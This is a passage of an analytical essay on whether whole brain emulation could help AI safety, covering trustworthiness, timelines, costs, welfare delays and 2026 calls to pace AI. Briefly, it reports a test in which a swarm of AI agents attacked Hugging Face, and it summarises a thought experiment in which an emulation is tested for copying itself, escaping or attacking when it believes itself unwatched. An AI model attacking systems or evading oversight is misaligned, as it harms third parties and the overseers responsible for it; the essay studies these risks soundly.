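- A concerted effort must be able to speed up emulation significantly.
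- The acceleration must not introduce other risks or ethical concerns.

Participants disagreed about when AGI would arrive, though many found short timelines plausible. Some speakers were very optimistic about the second condition. Robert McIntyre, of the brain preservation company Nectome, discussed uploading a human brain within five years, and thought a scan of every synapse could take a year and cost less than $100 million. David Dalrymple, known as davidad, presented a plan for a world in which AGI is ten years away. Sandberg and the AI safety researcher Lisa Thiergart later debated the plan in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, and the debate's organiser found the plan "huge if true".

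People can easily forget the third condition when they describe welfare measures as detracting from AI safety. The workshop report lists failed uploads, the mistreatment of conscious emulations and the ethics of virtual laboratory animals among its concerns. So a project that skipped its precautions to finish sooner would not meet one of the workshop's own conditions.

### Whether emulated people would stay trustworthy

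People can be selfish and cruel, so even a perfect copy of a person might not be safe. 80,000 Hours adds that human motives might not survive in an emulation's strange digital environment. An emulation might also discover that it can copy itself or edit its own mind, which no human has been able to do.

An imperfect copy of a brain raises further doubts. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026) is a memo by the user djbinder on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Claude, an AI model, wrote most of the appendices behind the memo's estimates, so the estimates are best treated as rough. The main text draws largely on the survey by Zanichelli and colleagues.

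The memo distinguishes how a neuron immediately responds to its inputs from how neurons and synapses change with experience. The immediate response seems robust, since people who lose a lot of brain tissue can often still think and speak. The process of change seems more delicate, since some antidepressants alter emotional processing, benzodiazepines impair memory, and changing a single amino acid in one enzyme measurably affects how people think. An emulation with slightly wrong rules for change might start as a good copy of its donor and then drift, as a person might after years on a drug. djbinder thinks uploading someone could easily produce a person who is "effectively drunk or insane".

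These rules are also hard to measure. The methods that show synapses in fine detail destroy the tissue, so they capture only a single moment, while learning takes hours or days. A team could instead run the emulation for a long time, such as a year of subjective time, and watch for changes in its character. But if the copy became mentally ill, it might suffer for much of that time.

People might compensate by choosing an exceptionally trustworthy donor, but Schons expects the first human emulations to be generic, combining data from many people and lacking any one person's memories and personality. In that case, nobody could cite a donor's good record as a reason to trust the emulation.

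An AI system might be worse in all these ways. But djbinder argues that researchers can already see far more of what happens inside language models than inside people, and will have spent much more effort on testing them. That comparison is somewhat unfair to emulations, because the software that runs an emulation can record every neuron, though researchers would still have to learn what the recordings mean, as they do with language models. The first premise seems plausible for an accurate copy of a good person in familiar circumstances, but early emulations probably wouldn't fit that description.

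### Whether partial success would speed up dangerous AI

*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that a true human emulation would be very helpful. It argues that solving nearly all the problems in emulation would be great, but that solving between 5% and 95% of them would be quite bad, because others could use the partial results to build more capable AI.

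The argument starts from the fact that some features of the brain are much harder to copy than others. Researchers will therefore learn to reproduce some of what makes human brains powerful long before they can reproduce a person, and they may get the abilities without the kindness. Most ambitious projects stop halfway, and an emulation project that did so would leave behind tools for building AI but no emulated people to make it safer.

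Filling gaps in a brain emulation with machine learning would make it harder to trust. Suppose a team can't work out how synapses change and trains an artificial network to do the job instead. The emulation might behave like a person for 30 seconds, then gradually become something else as the artificial learning rule changes its synapses in ways a brain wouldn't. The team would have a more capable system but would have lost much of the reason to trust it.

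The post considers several ways to avoid the problem:

- **Keep the project secret.** Emulation is so large and difficult that a sealed project is unlikely to finish without leaks.
- **Copy the brain without understanding it.** In practice a team has to test small pieces and simplify them, and anyone who can copy a whole brain can also copy a useful part of one.
- **Freeze the synapses.** This hides the brain's learning rules, but the emulation can't form new memories or concepts. An emulation that is accurate for only a minute would be about as useful as a modern language model, which people already have.

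The last point is also a serious problem for the second premise, because an emulated safety researcher has to learn. Learning is what brain modellers understand least and what AI developers might most want to copy, and it is also one of the signs that an animal can suffer.

Bostrom made a narrower version of this objection. If the limits on emulation are scanning and computing power, researchers could succeed without learning much about how brains think. But the data they gather could easily lead to neuromorphic AI, which borrows ideas from the brain without copying a whole one. Bostrom considers neuromorphic AI less safe than other forms of AI, according to 80,000 Hours.

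Neuroscience has contributed little to recent AI, and djbinder estimates that spending $100 million on emulation would bring advanced AI forward by only about a day. The Forum post's author agrees that AI has taken few ideas from brains so far, but thinks this is because emulation has made little progress. Both could be right. A small programme that achieves little is probably harmless, but the risk of speeding up AI grows if it starts to work. This is a problem for supporters, because their argument depends on the research working.

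### The defence of mapping brains

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes argued in 2023 that connectomics, the mapping of brain wiring, seems very good for AI safety. Later, in comments on the LessWrong version of *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, he mostly agreed with the objection to projects that aim at true human emulation, but said he would judge each kind of brain research by what it makes possible.

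Byrnes thinks the cortex runs one large and fairly uniform learning algorithm, and that this is the dangerous part, because someone who understood it could build a powerful AI. He argues that a map of the whole brain would add very little to what researchers can learn about it, because the algorithm is so uniform that they can study it in small samples, as thousands of existing studies do.

Byrnes describes the brain regions behind innate drives as a tangle of a few thousand small groups of neurons, each with its own job, such as tracking loneliness. Researchers characterise about ten groups a year, so 3,000 would take them three centuries. A connectome could show which groups to study first and might help to explain compassion. He thinks AI developers can build AGI without this knowledge, so they won't discover it by default, but people who want to give an AI good motives may need it.

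The post's author replies that the original argument wasn't mainly about connectomics, but remains wary of accepting slightly faster AI progress in return for better safety, because safety researchers have often done so with bad results, and their funders couldn't tell in advance which projects would do harm. Byrnes agrees that this record is a reason for suspicion but thinks each argument still deserves consideration. The post's author would put more effort into delaying AGI, while Byrnes doubts that anyone can delay it indefinitely and wants to prepare for it.

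Byrnes's proposal has a clear welfare advantage, because a connectome can't feel anything. A project could map a mouse's brain, look for the circuits behind its social behaviour and never run an emulation. The advantage would disappear if the team emulated those circuits. Many of the innate drives involve pain, fear and distress, and some theories place the basis of experience in nearby parts of the brainstem.

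### What making emulations safe could do to them

Bradley and Saad raise a different objection, which applies even if the emulations turn out to be useful. In their thought experiment, once Emma, the composite human emulation, becomes coherent, her makers test her because they can't assume that she shares human values.

They put her in virtual worlds and make her believe she has escaped, to see whether she will copy herself or attack her enemies. When she chooses badly, they erase her memory, adjust her brain and try again. They induce stress or fear whenever she has an unwanted thought, until she stops having it. They also expose her to betrayal and bereavement, to check that her loyalty survives. This stage lasts about ten million subjective years. The company then makes many copies of her and tests them together for another ten billion.

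Bradley and Saad list ten ways this treatment plausibly wrongs Emma: creation, destruction, suffering, deception, brainwashing, surveillance, exploitation, confinement, stunting and disenfranchisement. The safety techniques cause most of these wrongs. For example, testing whether Emma behaves well when she thinks nobody is watching requires watching her without her knowledge.

Bradley and Saad argue that the company couldn't justify its actions as self-defence, because it destroyed many versions of Emma when they were too confused to threaten anyone, and because it created the danger by building her. They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating and aligning such systems, and that developers should wait until they have resolved these problems. They don't claim that ethical alignment is impossible or even unlikely.

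The enormous numbers aren't essential, and early emulations couldn't reach them anyway. djbinder's estimates allow at most about five times real time and 20,000 processors per emulation. At those limits, running ten million subjective years in two years would take a million emulations and 20 billion processors. A real team would have to test much less, which would reduce the mistreatment but leave the team less sure that the emulation was safe.

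A supporter of early emulation could reply that an emulation of a well-chosen volunteer would need no brainwashing, because the volunteer's values are already good. The volunteer could also agree, before the scan, to surveillance and some deception. This reply is reasonable for an accurate copy of one person and would deal with several of the ten wrongs, but it doesn't apply to a generic emulation or one whose personality drifts. Even an accurate copy might want to stop working, and a project that needed its labour to prevent a catastrophe would find it hard to let it stop.

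### When a human emulation could arrive

Schons began his research because he hoped emulation would make AI safer. He is now less certain, given how quickly AI is developing, and puts more weight on emulation's scientific uses. He thinks researchers could build an accurate emulation of a brain with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fly's, within three to eight years. His forecasts for larger brains assume that this succeeds.

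| Emulation | Optimistic date | Optimistic cost | How far off it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| First convincing mouse | 2030s | About $1 billion | Ten times the cost, ten more years |
| First human | Late 2040s | Tens of billions of dollars | Ten times the cost, 20 to 50 more years |

In the last column, the human date moves to between the late 2060s and the late 2090s. Schons doubts that AI will shorten the schedule much, even though it can speed up neuron tracing, because the work consists of dozens of steps that depend on one another. Many of these steps involve handling living or preserved tissue, and AI can't speed up the chemistry.

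McIntyre's figure of less than $100 million for a scan now looks very optimistic. Schons extrapolates from the mouse and estimates that the first human connectome would cost about $100 billion at current prices. djbinder estimates about $4 billion for an optimised setup that combines existing microscopes and tissue methods in a way nobody has tried at that scale.

The memo also asks what would happen if AGI came first and took over the intellectual work. Laboratories would still have to grow neurons, which take one to three months to mature, and then scan real brains. The estimates for each stage are:

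- 3 to 12 months to learn how neurons and synapses behave and change;
- 2 to 4 months to scan and emulate a mouse and check the result;
- 2 to 4 months to scan a human brain.

These stages mostly have to happen in order. djbinder estimates that they would take about six months in total if nearly everything works the first time, and thinks they could easily take more than a year. The shorter schedule allows only one or two attempts at emulating a mouse, and a cautious team might want to emulate monkeys too. On this view, emulation would arrive after the period when its supporters most want its help.

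### What an emulated researcher would cost

Even if emulations arrived in time, there might be very few of them. djbinder estimates that running one in real time would take the equivalent of 10,000 to 40,000 H100s, a type of processor widely used for AI. The limit is memory, because the machines have to store the state of about 170 trillion synapses. At $2 an hour per processor, running one emulation on 20,000 processors, the central estimate, would cost $40,000 an hour.

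An emulation that ran five times faster than real time would do five hours of thinking in each hour it ran, at a cost of $8,000 per hour of thought. The memo compares this with about $200 an hour for a senior professional. The same processors could instead run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model.

The memo uses a forecast that the world will have 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. One per cent of them could run 20 emulations for $800,000 an hour. At full speed, the emulations would do as much thinking as a hundred people, but a safety project could hire more than a hundred people with that budget.

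Nobody will run a human emulation on 2026 hardware, so the dollar prices will be out of date by the time one exists. The comparison with AI should last longer, because cheaper processors lower the cost of both. But it rests on an estimate of how much biological detail an emulation needs, and nobody knows how much that is. djbinder cites the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's central estimate of the computing needed to match the brain's abilities, which is roughly a thousand times lower than the computing needed to simulate its biology. If engineers could compress an emulation that much without changing the person, it would cost tens of dollars an hour to run.

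One way to compress an emulation would be to train a smaller network to imitate it. djbinder suspects that this could work for the next few seconds of behaviour but is much less confident about months or years. The training data would have to come from running the full emulation, perhaps through years of subjective experience. Trying to make emulations affordable could therefore create far more experience that might involve suffering than building the first one did.

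If high costs mean that only a few can run, at roughly human speed, emulations will arrive gradually, as Eckersley and Sandberg wanted. But so few emulations, at that speed, would contribute little to a race against AI.

Researchers might still find an emulation useful to study as a working example of human values, and could use what they learn to design other AI. This would take far fewer copies than a workforce would, though one emulation might not represent people in general. djbinder doubts it would add much, because researchers can already question living people, and language models have learned much about human values from what people write. Timing would matter here too, since AI developers could use the results only if they had them in time.

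### Comparing the dates with forecasts of AGI

djbinder expects AGI within 20 years and probably within five to ten, and sees essentially no overlap with the dates for human emulation. Other forecasts make this less clear-cut. In July 2026 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus put the first general AI system at October 2032. That is before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation by about 15 years, and might be before the first mouse.

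The slower view comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026). Its median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree AGI exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median expert expected it in 2050, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) in 2047. Those dates are close to Schons's late 2040s.

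The institute's definition required an AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. A less capable system could still be dangerous, so emulated safety researchers might have to arrive well before 2050 to be useful. The institute also thinks recent benchmark results suggest that its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

The chance of having a human emulation before AGI depends heavily on the AGI forecast. The experts' two figures together imply about a 60% chance that AGI won't exist by 2050. For a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10% chance that a human emulation will work by then, which seems generous given Schons's error bars. If the two are independent, the chance of having an emulation and no AGI by 2050 is 6%. If the chance of no AGI by 2050 is only 10%, the result falls to 1%.

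Progress in AI and progress in emulation probably aren't independent. Slow progress in AI would also slow development of the software that traces neurons, which lowers both figures. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that both technologies arrive much later, with emulation first. But even on the slow forecast, emulated people probably wouldn't be ready in time, and if they were, they would still have to be trustworthy, affordable and willing to help.

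An international halt to AI development could improve these odds far more than extra funding for emulation could. djbinder thinks emulations could matter for the transition mainly under such a halt. In Bradley and Saad's story, governments ban more advanced AI after a series of disasters in the 2030s, and the company doesn't emulate a human brain until about 2080.

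## How much delay welfare measures would cause

Emulated people are most likely to be useful during a halt to AI development, but only if someone finishes an emulation before the halt breaks down. A project would therefore lose the most from delay during a halt. The loss would depend on how long its welfare measures take, and many take hardly any time.

### Which measures take time

The times below are rough estimates for a project whose hardware can run its emulations in real time.

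| Measure | Time it adds |
|---|---|
| Simpler species and isolated circuits first | None, unless the team adds a species for welfare reasons alone |
| Short runs, exposure logs and stop conditions | Days or weeks of programming |
| Sedated runs before waking ones | Weeks |
| Five review checkpoints | Almost nothing to more than a year |
| Running slower than the hardware allows | Weeks to more than two years |
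| Waiting for a proven test for consciousness | Decades, or forever |

A team in a hurry would start with simpler brains anyway. In *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, djbinder points out that scanning a human brain destroys it, so a team that failed to record an important molecule couldn't go back for it. Any team would therefore want to scan and emulate at least one whole mouse brain first, and perhaps many. Robert McIntyre, one of the optimists at the 2023 workshop, also stressed experimenting on simpler brains first, according to the Foresight Institute. In a talk there on shortening the schedule, Randal Koene of Carboncopies recommended working up from networks simulated in silicon.

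Adding a species purely for welfare reasons takes time. A monkey stage would probably take at least as long as the mouse stage, for which djbinder allows two to four months.

Short runs save computer time, which makes up for some of the time spent on programming. Sedated runs use more computer time. If a team replaces 200 waking hours with 600 sedated ones, the work takes another 17 days on a single machine.

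Deliberately running tests slowly would cause far more delay. A thousand ten-minute tests, run one after another, take a week at real-time speed and about two years and three months at 1/120 of that speed. More machines would help only with tests that don't depend on each other's results. Slowing down only the first 20 tests of a new model would add a little over two weeks.

How long reviews take depends on the reviewers. AI companies have begun to use waiting periods for a different purpose, and their length gives a rough idea of the possible delay. According to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*, the AI company Anthropic now waits 14 days after training a model before using it to research the capabilities of the next one. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Five checkpoints would add ten weeks with 14-day waits,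 or 10 to 15 months with waits of 60 to 90 days.

Some of that time can overlap with other work. A panel that already knows the project could examine the evidence during the months that laboratory-grown neurons take to mature. The longest delays would come from finding and appointing a panel after the team is ready to continue.

Functional tests can't show whether software feels, so waiting for a proven test for consciousness would be open-ended. A rule that nobody may run a mouse emulation until such a test exists would amount to a ban.

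### What a delay could cost during a pause

The case for urgency is strongest in the scenario djbinder models, where AI becomes powerful enough to help build emulations within about a year, governments then agree to pause further AI development, and the pause might collapse at any time.

Let *h* be the hazard, the rate at which the pause tends to collapse, per month. Let *T* be the number of months it takes to build an emulation and *D* the delay that welfare measures add. The chance that the delay makes the emulation miss the pause is

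*e^(−hT) × (1 − e^(−hD))*

The first part is the chance that the pause lasts until the emulation would have been ready without the delay. The second is the chance that the pause then collapses before the delayed emulation is ready.

A delay matters little if the pause is either very fragile or very stable. With *T* at 12 months and a six-month delay, the chance is 0.2% if pauses last two months on average, because most would collapse too early anyway. It is 4.4% if they last ten years on average. The worst case falls in between, at

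*h = ln(1 + D/T) ÷ D*

For a six-month delay, this rate is about 0.068 a month, which corresponds to an average pause of about 15 months. The chance of missing the pause because of the delay is 14.8%.

The effect on the risk of catastrophe depends on how likely such a world is and how much emulations would help in it. djbinder gives a 10% chance that emulations would be useful in principle and, if so, a 10% chance that politics would permit a pause, or 1% overall. In that world, having emulations before the pause ends would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Someone more optimistic might put the two chances at 50% and 40%, or 20% overall.

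| Delay | Worst-case chance of missing the pause because of it | Added risk of catastrophe, if such a world has a 1% chance | The same, at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 2.9% | 0.003 percentage points | 0.06 |
| 6 months | 14.8% | 0.015 | 0.3 |
| 12 months | 25% | 0.025 | 0.5 |

### Which inputs are guesses

All of these figures are guesses, though some are better founded than others. The 12 months come from estimates of how long it takes to grow neurons and prepare tissue. The two 10% figures are judgements about politics and about technology that doesn't exist. djbinder calls the value of having emulations in time "very underconstrained" and the ten-point cut generous. Nobody knows *h* either, so the table uses the value that makes delay look worst.

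The formula also assumes that the pause is equally likely to collapse in any month. A real agreement might instead have an expiry date. A 12-month project delayed by six months would finish in time under an 18-month agreement but not under a 15-month one. A team that knew the date could choose welfare measures that fit the time available.

The worst-case chance that a delay makes the project miss the pause depends only on the ratio of the delay, *D*, to the build time, *T*, so a longer build time lowers it. If governments paused AI before it could do much of the research, emulation might take 20 years, in line with Schons's optimistic date. A six-month delay would then have less than a 1% chance of making the project miss the pause, even with the worst hazard.

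Measures that slow the field today have an even smaller effect. djbinder estimates that everything emulation researchers achieve before AGI would shorten the later schedule by only half a month to three months, because AI would soon redo most of it. Even a complete stop to emulation research until AGI would add at most three months, which in the worst case comes to 0.008 percentage points at the 1% figure. A year of reviews on fly and mouse projects would have a small fraction of that effect. So on this model, the delays that matter are those during the pause.

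### Whether the 2026 calls for a slowdown change the numbers

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic welcomed the letter, according to *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026). In September, Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk.

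These are calls for something milder than the pause in djbinder's model. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, the letter's signatories ask for the ability to brake if necessary, but don't call for a stop or a pause. One of them, Danny Sawyer of Google, thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but would still rather have a plan than panic. Amodei says pacing doesn't mean halting training, and in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) he calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable".

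Anthropic has since postponed the main training of its next flagship model by at least six weeks, but smaller-scale research continues, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). Six weeks is far too short to build an emulation. Even if a two-year delay moved the Metaculus forecast for AGI from 2032 to 2034, AGI would still arrive more than ten years before Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation.

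The letter is relevant to the second 10%, the chance that a pause would be politically possible, because governments that already had the tools could agree on one faster. Tripling that guess to 30% raises the worst-case harm of a six-month delay from 0.015 to about 0.044 percentage points. Neither the letter nor the essays give a reason to raise the chance that emulations would be useful.

A proposal from OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman comes closer to djbinder's scenario. UA.News reports that they want flexible limits on how much smarter than humans a superintelligence may become. If governments held AI at such a limit for years, researchers would have AI that could speed up emulation, while nobody could build much stronger AI. But if people could already control AI at that limit, emulated people would have less to contribute.

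### How each side reads the result

If we use the 1% figure, a six-month delay has at worst about a 1 in 6,750 chance of causing a catastrophe. If we use the 20% figure, the chance is at worst about 1 in 340.

Supporters of speed can reply that small probabilities matter when the loss is very large. If the catastrophe killed everyone alive, the expected loss would be about 1.2 million lives on the lower figure and 24 million on the higher one, not counting future generations. Six months of review, by comparison, might prevent a few thousand hours of suffering in emulated mice, which may feel nothing. Anyone who accepts all these inputs and compares expected losses this way should conclude that the review isn't worth it.

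People who put the test subjects first compare the probability of harm with the probability of the benefit that would justify it. Someone who thinks there is a 25% chance that software can feel should see a roughly similar chance that a careless project will hurt a great many subjects. The benefit depends on several guesses all being right. Bradley and Saad say that morally acceptable AI development should avoid both unaligned AI and the mistreatment of systems that merit moral consideration. On that view, a small reduction in one danger doesn't automatically justify the other.

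The supporters' arithmetic also leads to the strange conclusion that the team shouldn't take weekends off, because a single day's delay during the pause would lose about 8,000 lives in expectation. Supporters might accept this, since people do work through weekends in an emergency. But very small effects in the other direction count just as much, which is a harder problem for them. If partial progress on emulation helps people to build dangerous AI, as *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues, delay could save lives. An effect of 0.015 percentage points would be enough to offset the expected lives lost in a six-month delay, and nobody can estimate the effects of emulation research that precisely.

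The calculation is therefore most useful for setting an upper limit. Someone who accepts the 20% figure and believes that emulation research doesn't speed up other AI has a serious reason to avoid delays of several months during a pause. For someone who accepts neither claim, the model gives little reason to hurry.

### Whether a scandal could stop the field

Caution might also save time. If journalists learned that a company had run thousands of emulated mice in something like a continuous seizure, funders might withdraw and governments might ban the work.

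As a rough illustration, suppose a scandal stopped emulation research for 14 years, about as long as the lapse of an American ethics board held up federal money for IVF embryo research. A six-month review would then save time on average if it lowered the chance of the scandal by more than 3.6 percentage points (6 ÷ 168 months). If the scandal stopped research for only five years, the review would have to lower the chance by more than 10 points.

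A recent incident in AI suggests that an event can change people's minds without hurting anyone. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Amodei cites the attack as one of his two reasons for slowing down, although he acknowledges that it hurt nobody and did minimal economic damage. He worries about what a more capable swarm could do. A scandal over emulated mice could similarly make people worry about emulated humans.

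But the public may not care much about emulated animals. Even Webb, who felt uneasy about the hobbyists' virtual flies, didn't want people to stop. An emulated mouse that appears to grimace would probably provoke a stronger reaction, though nobody knows how strong. The argument also won't persuade people who think emulation research does more harm than good, since they might welcome a halt.

A team that carefully measures its own exposure may be easier to embarrass, because critics can quote numbers from its log. It therefore has a reason to explain its runs publicly before someone else does. Without a log, though, the team would find it harder to answer exaggerated accusations.

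### Whether caution hands the lead to careless teams

The *Pacing the Frontier* letter says that every AI company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone. Emulation teams could face the same pressure. If a careful team spends an extra year on reviews, a rival that skips them may emulate a mouse first, attract the funding and establish the field's usual practices.

This objection is strongest if one team's success would make the other's runs unnecessary. Suppose only one of two teams will get the money to build a mouse emulation. The careful team would need 2,000 runs with its reviews, and its rival would need 10,000. If the reviews cut the careful team's chance of getting the money from 60% to 40%, the expected number of runs with the reviews is 6,800. Dropping the reviews would lower that number only if the careful team then needed fewer than about 4,700 runs. If it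 became as careless as its rival and also needed 10,000, the expected number would rise to 10,000.

If both teams will finish their projects whatever happens, the order in which they finish does not affect the number of runs, so the careful team has no welfare reason to hurry.

A leading team might also improve how others behave. Amodei says that when recruits choose Anthropic for a responsible practice and tell the companies they turned down, those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. This could work well in a field as small as emulation, where losing a few good researchers would hurt. Amodei has an obvious interest in describing his company's influence this way, but he also concedes that being ahead speeds up the field. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects more strongly that Anthropic, by racing to set an example, induces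 others to race too.

The competition argument mostly applies to the slowest measures. A team doesn't lose its lead by keeping runs short or logging them, but it could by running everything at 1/120 speed. Rules requiring every team to undergo review would remove much of the problem, because they would slow all the competitors. Amodei makes the same point about AI, arguing that only a law can ensure that most companies comply. Teams in countries without a review law would still have an advantage.
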